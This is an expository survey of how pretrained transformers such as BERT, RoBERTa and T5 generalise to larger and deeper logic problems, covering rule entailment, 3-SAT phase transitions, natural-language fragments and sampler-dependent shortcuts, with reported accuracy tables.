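# Length and size generalisation of pretrained transformers on symbolic reasoning tasks

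## What it means to train on short problems and test on long ones

Length generalisation is the ability of a model to stay accurate on inputs longer than any it met in training. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) examines how long a transformer's training sequences must be before its accuracy carries over to "much longer, previously unseen inputs". Size generalisation is the ability to stay accurate on problems with more variables or objects than any in the training set. The two usually come together, and Xiao and Liu (2024), in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, treat them as one difficulty, describing models that train on problems of "smaller lengths or sizes" and then struggle with larger ones.

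Researchers usually test length and size generalisation on logical and symbolic problems, because a program can generate them at any size and a solver can supply the correct answers. In a typical experiment, they take a transformer pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, train it further on small yes-or-no logic problems, and then measure its accuracy on larger problems of the same kind.

### From text to a label

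A transformer turns each token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed list) into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention replaces every vector with a weighted average over the sequence, which lets information pass between tokens, and a small network then processes each position separately. Self-attention ignores word order (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*), so the transformer also needs a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each token is. BERT adds a learned vector for each position, while T5, the model Raffel and colleagues introduced, adjusts the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them. The number of layers is fixed by the network's design, for example at 12 or 24 in two versions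 of BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), so an input of 2,000 tokens passes through as many layers as an input of 20.

Pretraining gives such a network a general command of language without hand-made labels. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hid 15% of the tokens at random, and trained BERT to predict the hidden ones from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on labelled examples of one task, usually adjusting every weight. The labelled sets for the logic tasks are large by the standards of fine-tuning, often more than 100,000 examples, because new examples are very easy to generate.

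A pretrained model predicts words, so it has to be adapted to give a label such as "true" or "false". BERT has a special marker at the front of every input, and for fine-tuning Devlin and colleagues add one layer that turns the marker's final vector into a score for each possible label. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, use this method with RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Their model outputs a single number, and a value above zero counts as "true". Raffel and colleagues cast every task as text in and text out, so a T5 classifier has no label layer and instead learns to generate one word. For satisfiability that word is "sat" or "unsat", as in Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*. Under either method the model answers without writing out any steps,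 which is called direct prediction, so all the computation has to fit into a fixed number of layers.

### Satisfiability and rule entailment

A set of statements is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes all of them true. Richardson and Sabharwal give an example with two people. Bob is round, and Alan is blue, rough and young. Anyone round is big, all rough people are green, and big people are not green. These statements can all be true, with Bob big and not green and Alan green and not big, so the correct label is "sat". Adding the statement that Bob is green changes the label to "unsat", because Bob is round and therefore big, and big people are not green.

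The second task, rule entailment, asks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In an example from Clark and colleagues, the facts include that Bob is big, and the rules include that big people are rough and that all rough people are green. The statement "Bob is green" is therefore true. Another rule is that people are kind if they are young and round, but nothing in the text implies that Bob is young, so "Bob is kind" cannot be proved. Clark and colleagues make a closed-world assumption, meaning that they treat any statement that cannot be proved as false, so the answer is "false".

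Entailment and satisfiability are closely related tasks. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) states that a set of premises entails a conclusion exactly when the premises together with the negated conclusion are unsatisfiable. In the first example, Alan must be green because adding "Alan is not green" would produce a contradiction. This equivalence holds in ordinary logic but not unchanged under the closed-world assumption, which is why Richardson and Sabharwal used a later version of the Clark data, without that assumption, when they converted it to satisfiability.

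Most satisfiability experiments generate their problems in a more regular form. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) give the standard definitions in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*. A variable can be true or false, and a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals. Richardson and Sabharwal turn such clauses into English rules about food. The rule "If carrot and not steak then apples" is equivalent to the clause "no carrot, or steak, or apples", because both fail only for someone who has carrots but neither steak nor apples.

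### What can grow

"Longer" can refer to several quantities that an experimenter can change. Problem size, written n, is the number of variables, objects or nodes in an instance. Input length is the number of tokens the model reads. It usually grows with problem size, but either can change while the other stays nearly the same. For example, Richardson and Sabharwal use a second rule language with sentences such as "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker". Such a rule applies to every person in the problem, so the number of variables grows with the number of names. With only five to eight predicates (doctor, baker and so on), they reach problems with 16 to 70 variables without the text growing in proportion.

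In *Unravelling the Logic*, Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues (2025) instead add sentences from a second problem that shares no nouns with the first and leaves its answer unchanged. The text gets longer and contains more nouns, but the part of the problem that determines the answer stays the same size.

Reasoning depth is the number of inference steps the answer requires. Clark and colleagues label each provable question with the depth of its shallowest proof. Depth 0 means the statement appears in the text. The question about Bob being green has depth 2. Their training sets have different maximum depths, but the theories always have 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. A question of depth 5 can therefore be deeper than anything in training and still come with a paragraph of a length seen in training.

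Test problems can also use words or numbers outside the training range without being longer. The 2025 study of numerical problems by Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues uses sentences such as "At most 25 doctors are artists". If at most 35 non-doctors are artists, there can be at most 60 artists, so adding "At least 100 engineers are artists" makes the set unsatisfiable. The training problems use numbers from 10 to 50. Some test problems use numbers from 1,000 to 5,000, and others replace the nouns with professions absent from training or with symbols such as P_1. None of these changes makes the logic harder. A separate scale test uses 13 to 16 nouns, compared with 5 to 12 in training.

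Vocabulary can confound a length test. If each new object gets a new name, larger problems contain tokens that the model never had to use during fine-tuning, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to length. An experimenter can rule this out by using only names from the training problems in the larger test problems.

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines length more abstractly, as the number of state changes that a process applies to a starting state. In the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, each 1 flips the running answer and each 0 leaves it unchanged. By this measure, a thirty-bit string gets longer as more of its bits are 1s, even though its token count stays the same.

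Test data is in-distribution if the procedure that made the training data also made the test data, and out-of-distribution if a different procedure made it. An in-distribution test can consist entirely of new problems. Clark and colleagues, for instance, set aside a random 20% of their questions and make sure that no theory appears on both sides of the split. Every change described above, from more variables to bigger numbers, makes a test out-of-distribution, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a model failed at. Out-of-distribution drops in performance reported in two papers may come from quite different changes.

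### Ten variables against fifty

Random 3-SAT shows how hard it is to move one quantity alone. The usual recipe, which *An Empirical Analysis of Search in GSAT* sets out, picks three variables at random for each clause, negates each with probability one half, and repeats until there are enough clauses. How many clauses is enough depends on the clause-to-variable ratio α, the number of clauses m divided by n. At about 4.3 clauses per variable roughly half of random problems are satisfiable and solvers have to work hardest. (The balance point shifts for small n, so the figures that follow are round ones.)

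A larger test problem needs more clauses to stay near this ratio. If an experimenter went from 10 variables to 50 and kept the clause count at 43, the ratio would fall below 1, nearly every problem would be satisfiable, and a model could score well by always answering "sat". Adding clauses also makes the text longer. The food rule above has seven words and a full stop, but some words split into several tokens and other clauses may be phrased slightly more fully, so a dozen tokens per clause is a fair estimate.

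| | 10 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses, at 4.3 per variable | 43 | 215 |
| Input length, at 12 tokens per clause | about 500 tokens | about 2,600 tokens |
| Possible truth assignments | 1,024 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Possible distinct clauses | 960 | 156,800 |
| Mentions of each variable | about 13 | about 13 |
| Average gap between mentions of one variable | about 40 tokens | about 200 tokens |
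| Average number of clauses shared by a given pair of variables | about 3 | about 0.5 |

Each variable appears as often in the large problem as in the small one, but its mentions are five times as far apart, so attention has to connect tokens over longer distances. The large problem is also sparser. With 10 variables, a given pair appears together in about three clauses on average, but with 50, many pairs never share a clause, and any contradiction between them has to involve other variables.

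Vocabulary also changes with problem size. Richardson and Sabharwal draw their variables from a list of around 50 food nouns. Their main training problems have at most 12 variables, so a model trained on them has seen every noun in a 50-variable problem, but never more than 12 in one training input. They left out verbs because longer phrases would have pushed hard problems past the token limits of some models. Even the small problem in the table roughly fills the 512 tokens that T5 handled in pretraining.

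Reasoning depth is harder to measure, since a 3-SAT problem has no single chain of steps to count. The amount of work a solver does is a rough substitute. Richardson and Sabharwal ran the theorem prover Z3 on their problems and counted how often it hit a conflict and had to backtrack. It averaged 3.4 conflicts on problems with 5 to 12 variables and 22.0 on problems with 20 to 50.

### Why a fall with size is evidence, and why it is ambiguous

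A correct procedure for either task is the same for instances of any size. For rule entailment, the procedure is to apply the rules to the known facts, add whatever follows, and stop when nothing new appears. Xiao and Liu prove more generally that, for problems that can be solved in steps, a model that has learned the single step perfectly can solve instances of any size by repeating it, as long as the dependencies between steps are given. A model with such a procedure should do as well on 50 variables as on 10, provided it can carry the procedure out. When accuracy falls with size, the model may have learned something tied to the training sizes, perhaps a surface regularity that happened to go with the right label.

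The proviso matters a lot for classifiers. Xiao and Liu's theory concerns models that write out their intermediate steps. They set direct prediction aside, citing earlier proofs that learning from inputs and answers alone is not possible in general. A model that gives only a label can repeat a step only as many times as its layers allow. It might fail on longer problems because it has learned the right step but has too few layers, or because an otherwise sound method breaks down when tokens appear at positions beyond the training range. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro encounter this ambiguity when the accuracy of GPT models drops as variables are added. They suggest that the larger search space or the longer text could explain the drop, but their experiment cannot separate the two.

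The first of these explanations would apply to any solver. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The number of truth assignments also doubles with each new variable. An ordinary solver takes longer on harder problems but still answers correctly. For example, Zhang and colleagues use the solver MiniSat to label random problems with 75 variables, and it makes many more branching decisions near the critical ratio. A classifier under direct prediction cannot take longer on harder problems, so whatever it cannot finish within its layers shows up as error. Fifty variables is a small problem for a modern solver, which makes a classifier's failure at that size look worse than it may be.

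How much of a drop in accuracy this explanation can account for depends on the task. When every clause has two literals, the problem is 2-SAT, which an algorithm can solve in time proportional to the length of the formula. The rule-chaining questions of Clark and colleagues need similarly little computation. If accuracy collapses on these tasks, the difficulty of the underlying problem explains much less of the drop, though the limit on layers still applies.

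Accuracy at the training sizes also matters, as does the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without reading the problem (50% when the two labels are equally common). Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers trained from scratch could not fit even their training data on the odd-or-even task. In that case, low accuracy on longer strings is not evidence about length generalisation, because the models had not learned the task at the training lengths.

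## How accuracy falls as satisfiability problems grow

### RuleTaker and deeper proofs

The earliest large test had encouraging results. In 2020 Clark and colleagues released RuleTaker, a collection of rule-entailment questions, and used it to test whether a model trained on short proofs can handle longer ones. RuleTaker has five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum proof depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa-large on each dataset and tested every copy on the depth-5 test set. The table shows accuracy on the deeper questions, in per cent.

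| Deepest training question | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

The optimistic result is in the bottom row, where a model trained only on proofs of up to three steps answered 97.6% of the five-step questions correctly. Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers could act as limited "soft theorem provers" over language.

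The depth-0 model scored 10 to 12% on the deep true-or-false questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it consistently applied a wrong policy. Every provable fact in its training data was stated in the text, so it learned to call all other facts false. This policy fits the training data perfectly but fails on most deep questions, which ask about facts that the rules prove true.

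Clark and colleagues took questions whose answer was "true" and deleted one sentence at a time from the text. Deleting a sentence that every proof needs should change the answer to "false", and the model trained up to depth 5 made this change 81% of the time. They also tested models on a few hand-written rule sets. On the largest, which had 12 rules about an electrical circuit, accuracy fell with deeper training, from 97.5% for the depth-1 model to 86.0% for the depth-3 model and 76.7% for the depth-5 model. Almost all the extra errors came from a kind of false statement that the random generator had hardly ever produced.

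The RuleTaker problems also did not grow in size, and the deepest test question went only two steps beyond the best model's training range. Later benchmarks were shallow too. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) notes that ProofWriter, the successor to RuleTaker, stopped at five steps. It reports that language models fail on straight chains of more than ten inference steps written in the logic programming language Prolog.

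### Problems that are hard to guess

A year after RuleTaker, Richardson and Sabharwal argued that its problems were easy. They converted the questions to satisfiability problems and ran the solver Z3 on them. Z3 averaged 0.0 conflicts, and in the median problem it made no decisions about variables' values. It could solve nearly everything by unit propagation, which means applying any rule whose conditions are already known and repeating until nothing changes. The RuleTaker language can express NP-complete problems, but a generator that picks facts and rules at random seldom produces a hard one.

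To find hard problems on purpose, Richardson and Sabharwal went back to work from the 1990s on random 3-SAT, where the clause-to-variable ratio α = m/n largely determines whether a problem has a solution. A short calculation explains why the ratio matters so much. A clause with three literals fails only when all three are false, so it rules out one eighth of all truth assignments. Out of 2ⁿ assignments, the average number that survive m random clauses is therefore

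2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ = (2 × (7/8)^α)ⁿ.

With 50 variables and α = 3, about two million assignments survive on average, and nearly every problem is satisfiable. At α = 6 the average is 0.005. The share of problems with at least one solution cannot exceed the average number of solutions, so fewer than one problem in 200 is satisfiable. With 10 variables the same ratio gives an average of 0.34, which leaves room for up to a third of problems to be satisfiable. The switch from "almost always" to "almost never" thus becomes sharper as n grows. (The average is a poor guide near the switch itself. At 4.3 clauses per variable a 50-variable problem has nearly 400 solutions on average, yet about half of all problems have none.)

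Far from the phase change, a reader can guess the label by counting sentences and nouns. Within the phase-change region, the ratio gives almost no information about the label, because problems with the same counts are satisfiable about half the time. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, put the critical ratio at about 4.267 and show that the running time of the solver MiniSat peaks near it. They attribute the peak to a lack of useful rules of thumb there, which forces the solver to search exhaustively. Problems well below the critical ratio have so many solutions that one is easy to find, and problems well above it usually contain a contradiction that the solver finds quickly.

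The position of the region depends on the number of variables, n. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026), a paper on graph neural networks, uses a formula that Crawford and Auton fitted in 1996, which puts the 50/50 point at about 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3) clauses. That is 93 clauses for 20 variables, or 4.65 per variable, and 217 clauses for 50 variables, or 4.34 per variable. A test that kept the ratio at 4.65 while moving from 20 to 50 variables would therefore contain too many unsatisfiable problems.

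### Sampling for hardness

Richardson and Sabharwal generate their English problems in five steps:

1. Take a set of n variables and choose a number of clauses m such that m/n falls within a given range.
2. For each clause, choose a length. It has three literals with a set probability and two otherwise, so a probability of 1 gives pure 3-SAT.
3. Draw that many different variables and negate each one with a fixed probability.
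4. Pick an English sentence pattern of the right length, such as "If X and not Y then Z", and fill in the nouns.
5. Once there are m sentences, add the problem to the dataset and start on the next.

Step 1 controls the difficulty. Richardson and Sabharwal use what they call hard sampling, which draws most problems from the range of α where 40 to 60% of problems are satisfiable, and a few from just outside it for variety. Their main dataset of food rules has 187,000 problems with 5 to 12 variables, with each size equally represented.

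T5 was trained on 10-variable problems sampled in three ways, and each version was tested on problems with 5 to 10 variables. Hard sampling gave 86.4% accuracy on hard test problems, compared with 78.7% for naive sampling, which picks α at random from a wide range, and 77.1% for biased sampling, which takes only easy problems from the two extremes. On easy test problems, the accuracies were 92.4%, 89.7% and 88.4% respectively. Naive sampling was hardly better than training only on easy problems, probably because most values of α in a wide range give easy problems. Training on hard problems also gave the best accuracy on easy ones.

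Richardson and Sabharwal then used the generator to test models trained on RuleTaker itself. RuleTaker texts contain bare facts and one-condition rules, which pure 3-SAT lacks, so they allowed the same variable to be drawn more than once in step 3. The clause "A or A or A" is then the fact A, and a clause with two different variables becomes a one-condition rule. The resulting problems had only 5 to 7 variables, to keep them about as large as the originals. T5's accuracy fell from 97.5% on the standard RuleTaker test to 57.7% on this harder version, and RoBERTa's fell from 98.7% to 59.6%. Always answering with the most common label would have scored 43.0% on the standard test and 50.0% on the harder one.

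This is a collapse without any growth in size. It shows that a high score on a randomly generated logic benchmark can depend almost entirely on what the generator happened to produce. Hardness may not be the only cause, though. The retrofitted texts come from a different procedure and probably mix facts and rules in different proportions, so the models also faced a shift in surface form. (BERT models on SimpleLogic, a related set of rule problems, turned out to be sensitive to exactly such shifts.)

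### From 5 variables to 50

For the main size test, Richardson and Sabharwal used T5-large, which has about 770 million weights. They fine-tuned it on problems of a single size (5, 8, 10 or 12 variables) and then on the whole range from 5 to 12. Before this, they trained each model on 60,000 easier 2-SAT problems, because training was unstable otherwise. They used a separate set of problems with 20 to 50 variables only for testing. The table gives percentage accuracy on hard problems, where chance level is 50%.

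| Variables in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 95.9 | 75.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| 8 only | 94.0 | 81.6 | 67.5 | 58.3 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| 10 only | 89.7 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 60.1 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| 12 only | 91.1 | 80.7 | 70.1 | 60.3 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| 5 to 12 | 98.1 | 89.6 | 80.7 | 72.7 | 61.4 | 51.8 |

Every model trained on a single size loses accuracy steadily as the number of variables grows, and is at chance by 40 or 50 variables. Training on problems with 10 variables instead of 5 raises accuracy at 20 variables by almost ten points, but training on 12 instead of 10 gives no further gain at 20, 30 or 40.

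Training on a mixture of sizes recovers much more accuracy. Compared with training on 12 variables alone, it adds 10.6 points at 20 variables, 12.4 at 30 and 10.0 at 40. At 50 variables the gain shrinks to 1.8 points, and the model is barely better than chance. Its working range is therefore wider than that of the single-size models, but extends only to about four times the largest training size.

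The mixture of sizes may not explain all of the mixed model's advantage, because that model also had more training data. Richardson and Sabharwal trained the single-size models on small samples and the mixed model on the full set of about 150,000 problems. The mixed model also beats each single-size model at that model's own size, for example by 88.5% to 81.0% at 12 variables, so it had learned the task better. Measuring how much the variety of sizes adds would require training both kinds of model on the same number of examples.

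At 50 variables, the single-size models score 50.0 or 50.1% on both easy and hard problems. A program that only counted clauses and nouns would do very well on the easy ones, so these models were no longer using even that crude cue. A model that gave every problem the same answer would also score 50% on a balanced test.

At a dozen tokens per clause, a 20-variable problem in this test runs to about 1,100 tokens, twice the length T5 handled in pretraining. The grid therefore cannot separate the effect of extra variables from the effect of extra text. T5 can process inputs this long only because it encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Model size seems to matter less, since Richardson and Sabharwal found in an earlier round of experiments that the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 performed comparably.

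The same models did well on problems within the training range. T5 trained on 5 to 12 variables averaged 93.4% on new problems of those sizes, and RoBERTa averaged 89.5%. In the language of doctors and bakers, five to eight predicates and several names expand into 16 to 70 variables. T5 still scored 92.9% and RoBERTa 94.0% on problems with 60 to 70 variables, but the training data included problems of that size and the underlying rules used few predicates.

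### Longer texts with short proofs

*Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) ran a size test on more natural English. It used five fragments, each a small set of sentence patterns. The first consists of syllogistic sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", and the others add negated nouns ("non-artist"), transitive verbs ("Every artist chases some beekeeper") or relative clauses. The fragments differ in computational complexity, which is how fast the time or memory needed to decide satisfiability grows with problem size in the worst case. They range from NLOGSPACE, where problems need very little memory, through PTIME and NP to EXPTIME, where the time needed can grow exponentially.

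For each fragment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra on 60,000 problems of 15 to 30 sentences each, with the ratio of nouns to sentences set so that about half were satisfiable. Test problems used different nouns and verbs from the training problems and had up to 45 sentences, the most that fit in 512 tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Fragment | Complexity | 15–30 sentences | 30–40 | 40–45 |
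|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms with negated nouns | NLOGSPACE | 76 | 64 | 63 |
| Syllogisms with transitive verbs | NLOGSPACE | 93 | 89 | 86 |
| Relative clauses | PTIME | 94 | 94 | – |
| Relative clauses with negation | NP | 80 | 82 | – |
| Transitive verbs and negated nouns | EXPTIME | 74 | 72 | 71 |

Complexity does not predict accuracy here. The two least complex fragments scored 76% and 93%, and the most complex scored 74%. Accuracy also falls little with length, except on syllogisms with negated nouns. The averages understate that drop because XLNet barely learned the fragment and scored 61% even at the training sizes. RoBERTa, which did learn it, dropped from 86% to 62% at 30 to 40 sentences and then to 61%.

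Schlegel and colleagues warn against reading the table as evidence of good generalisation. In the unsatisfiable problems, the contradiction involved 3.50 sentences on average when the text had 15 to 30 sentences, and 3.58 when it had 30 to 45. The longer texts mostly added irrelevant sentences, so a model could pass this test by finding small contradictions in longer texts.

They therefore sorted the unsatisfiable problems by the length of the proof that a theorem prover found. Models trained on random problems, which mostly have short proofs, averaged 93% on problems with proofs of 12 lines or fewer and 68% on those with proofs of 42 lines or more. Training on proofs of 22 lines or more raised accuracy on the longest proofs to between 94 and 100% in four fragments, but accuracy on short proofs fell as low as 33%. A sound procedure would solve those easier problems too. Every problem in this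 test is unsatisfiable, so a model that leans towards answering "unsatisfiable" scores well even if it cannot solve them. On the negated-noun fragment, the model trained on long proofs was right on 100% of the problems with the longest proofs but only 57% of the satisfiable problems.

In a syllogism problem, a contradiction is a chain of sentences, such as "all artists are beekeepers, all beekeepers are carpenters, some artist is not a carpenter". For the last experiment, Schlegel and colleagues built unsatisfiable problems around chains of a chosen length, added random sentences, and made satisfiable counterparts by reversing one link. RoBERTa trained on chains of 2 to 6 links scored 96% on chains of up to 10. The same model scored only 54% on ordinary random problems from the same fragment, although its training had covered every type of contradiction that can occur there. Electra and XLNet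 failed to learn the chain problems at all. RoBERTa seems to have learned to detect chains, including ones longer than those it was trained on, but only in texts built like its training texts.

### Harder kinds of English

In a 2024 study of natural language satisfiability, separate from their numerical-quantifier work, Madusanka and colleagues revisited the question of complexity with a more careful design. They used five fragments of increasing expressive power. For each one, they used random sampling to locate the phase-change region, which they defined as the region where 35 to 65% of problems are satisfiable. In fragments with verbs, the region depends on the ratios of sentences to nouns and sentences to verbs. They fine-tuned T5-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, a 2021 relative of BERT, on 120,000 problems per fragment.

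Training problems had 6 to 16 nouns and verbs in total. The larger test problems had 16 to 24 nouns in the two fragments without transitive verbs, and 8 to 12 nouns with 8 to 24 verbs in the other fragments. The table gives the accuracy of T5, in per cent.

| What the fragment adds | Complexity | Training sizes | Larger, up to 20 | Larger, 20 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms with negated nouns | NLOGSPACE | 88.3 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
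| Relative clauses | NP | 80.7 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| Transitive verbs | EXPTIME | 79.5 | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| Verbs inside relative clauses | EXPTIME | 75.1 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Pronouns ("who admires him") | NEXPTIME | 70.1 | 64.3 | 58.0 |

At the problem sizes used in training, accuracy falls as complexity rises, by 18 points in total, and DeBERTa shows almost the same pattern. Madusanka and colleagues suggest that problems in the simplest fragment depend on short contradictions that are easy to recognise, and that harder fragments also produce longer texts. Text length can explain only part of the drop. Training problems with relative clauses average 129 words and those with transitive verbs average 97, yet T5 is slightly better on the problems with relative clauses.

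At the largest problem sizes, T5 loses 17.0 points of accuracy on the simplest fragment, syllogisms, and 6.6 points on the fragment with verbs inside relative clauses. The loss from growth therefore does not follow complexity, which is some evidence against the view that these models fail on large problems because the problems are inherently hard to solve. Syllogism problems still take little computation to solve at 24 nouns, yet accuracy fell most on them, though it also started highest.

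A further experiment by Madusanka and colleagues suggests that much of the complexity effect comes from how well the models had learned each fragment. When they trained one T5 on 600,000 problems from all five fragments together, accuracy on the pronoun fragment rose from 70.1% to 82.2%, and the gap between the easiest and hardest fragments shrank from 18 points to less than 5. When the five fragments shared only 120,000 problems, accuracy dropped on all of them, to between 68.0% and 74.1%. Madusanka and colleagues suspect that even in the expressive fragments most contradictions come from the simple sentences, which would mean that the random problems are seldom as hard as the language allows. Schlegel and colleagues found the same pattern in their fragments with verbs, where an estimated 90% of unsatisfiable problems contained a contradiction that involved no verbs. Worst-case complexity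 describes the hardest problems a language can express, and neither study could be sure of having sampled many of those.

### Later models

These classifiers are older models, with RoBERTa and T5 dating from 2019 and DeBERTa-v3 from 2021. Researchers have since moved mostly to larger models, which they test without fine-tuning and often allow to write out their steps, so their results are not directly comparable with those from direct prediction. In an early test of larger models, Madusanka and colleagues gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 problems with 5 to 10 variables, and only GPT-4 scored reasonably above chance.

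Hazra and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on 3-SAT problems with up to 10 variables, presented as menus that must satisfy a group of diners. When the models had to name a working menu or declare that none existed, accuracy dropped to about 10% in the phase-change region for every model except R1, which did better there than the others did on easy problems. Hazra and colleagues argue that hardness explains such drops better than size. Their problems were too small to show much about accuracy at large sizes.

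A bias towards answering "satisfiable" complicates these tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests seven public reasoning models with 14 to 120 billion weights on problems made harder mainly by adding clauses. It also reports that Llama 3.3 70B answered "satisfiable" to 88.3% of unsatisfiable problems. Zhang and colleagues found the same bias in most of the 12 models they tested, up to OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). At 75 variables, most of the models still answered "satisfiable" even when the ratio of clauses to variables was so high that almost no problem was satisfiable.

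To avoid the bias, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differs by a single edit, and counted a pair as correct only when a model got both right. Random guessing would score 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50, but the second figure is rough because only about a fifth of its 50-variable runs finished before timing out. The other models' ordinary accuracy was close to 50% from 25 variables on. On 2-SAT, which has a fast algorithm, GPT-5 still did well up to 50 variables, the largest size in that test, while Claude Opus 4 went back to calling almost every formula satisfiable.

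## Surface statistics that give the label away

The harder RuleTaker problems that cut T5's accuracy from 97.5% to 57.7% were no larger than the original ones, so the model had probably answered the original questions by some method other than inference. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, show what such a method can look like. (This is not the Zhang who tested GPT-5 on satisfiability in 2026.) They chose problems simple enough to prove that BERT could solve all of them, trained BERT until its scores were nearly perfect, and then showed that it had learned something other than the solution.

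### Problems that BERT has room to solve

Their problem set, SimpleLogic, consists of rule-entailment questions about one person, Alice. A fact is a sentence such as "Alice is smart", and a rule has the form "If smart and cautious, then sad". The adjectives, or predicates, come from a fixed list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answers. Each problem uses 5 to 30 predicates, with at most one fact per predicate, at most four rules per predicate, and one to three conditions in each rule. The rules contain no negation and no "or", so a program can answer every question by forward chaining, which means applying the rules until they yield no new facts. Reasoning depth runs from 0 to 6. For a statement with no proof, depth measures how far a search for a proof goes before it fails.

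Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT model by hand, without any training, so that it carries out forward chaining at one step per layer:

1. The first layer gathers each rule into a single vector with four slots of 64 numbers, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. In each slot, 63 numbers identify the predicate and the last one is its truth value, 1 for proved and 0 for not yet proved. Dummy conditions that are always true fill any empty slots. A fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions.
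2. In each later layer, three attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side) handle one condition slot each. A head compares its condition with the conclusion of every rule. Two different predicates score at most 0.75, while two copies of the same predicate score at least 1, and 1.25 if the conclusion already has the value 1. A large multiplier then puts nearly all the attention on the best match, and the head copies the truth value it finds there. The result lies between 0.8 and 1 for a true condition and between 0 and 0.2 for any other.
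3. The small network in the same layer adds the three results to get a sum s and computes 10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)], where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Three true conditions give a sum of at least 2.4, and the formula returns 1. If any condition is not yet proved, the sum is at most 2.2 and the formula returns 0. The conclusion therefore gets the value 1 exactly when all its conditions hold.
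4. The last layer does the same and also passes the truth value of the question's predicate to the marker at the front of the input, where BERT gives its label.

A BERT with n layers can answer every question up to depth n − 2 in this way. BERT-base has 12 layers, and the hand-built version scored 100% on problems up to depth 10. Its layers after the first all have identical weights, so each repeats the same step. SimpleLogic stops at depth 6, so a trained BERT that gets these questions wrong has enough layers, but training did not find the right weights.

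### The same problems from two samplers

More than 99.99% of the possible problems have 30 predicates and 120 rules, so uniform sampling would produce almost no problems of other sizes. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers that spread their problems over all sizes.

Rule-Priority first draws the numbers of predicates, facts and rules, then fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a question, and computes its label by forward chaining. Label-Priority instead starts by labelling each predicate true or false at random and arranging the predicates in levels. Every predicate above the first level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level before and have the same label as the predicate. The sampler then adds random rules, except any that would prove a false predicate from true ones, and takes the true predicates on the first level as the facts.

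Either sampler can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each sampler, 80,000 at each reasoning depth. They trained one copy of BERT-base on each set and a third on a mixture of the two. The table gives accuracy in per cent by depth. The last row uses a slight variant of Label-Priority, whose problems tend to have more alternative proofs.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
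|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
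| Both | Label-Priority variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

BERT does well only on problems from the sampler it trained on, whereas a model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well in every row, since the correct procedure does not depend on how the problems were sampled. When trained on both samplers, BERT does well on both but still fails on a third that differs only slightly. All the test problems have the same range of sizes and depths as the training problems, so length does not explain the drop to 57.3%.

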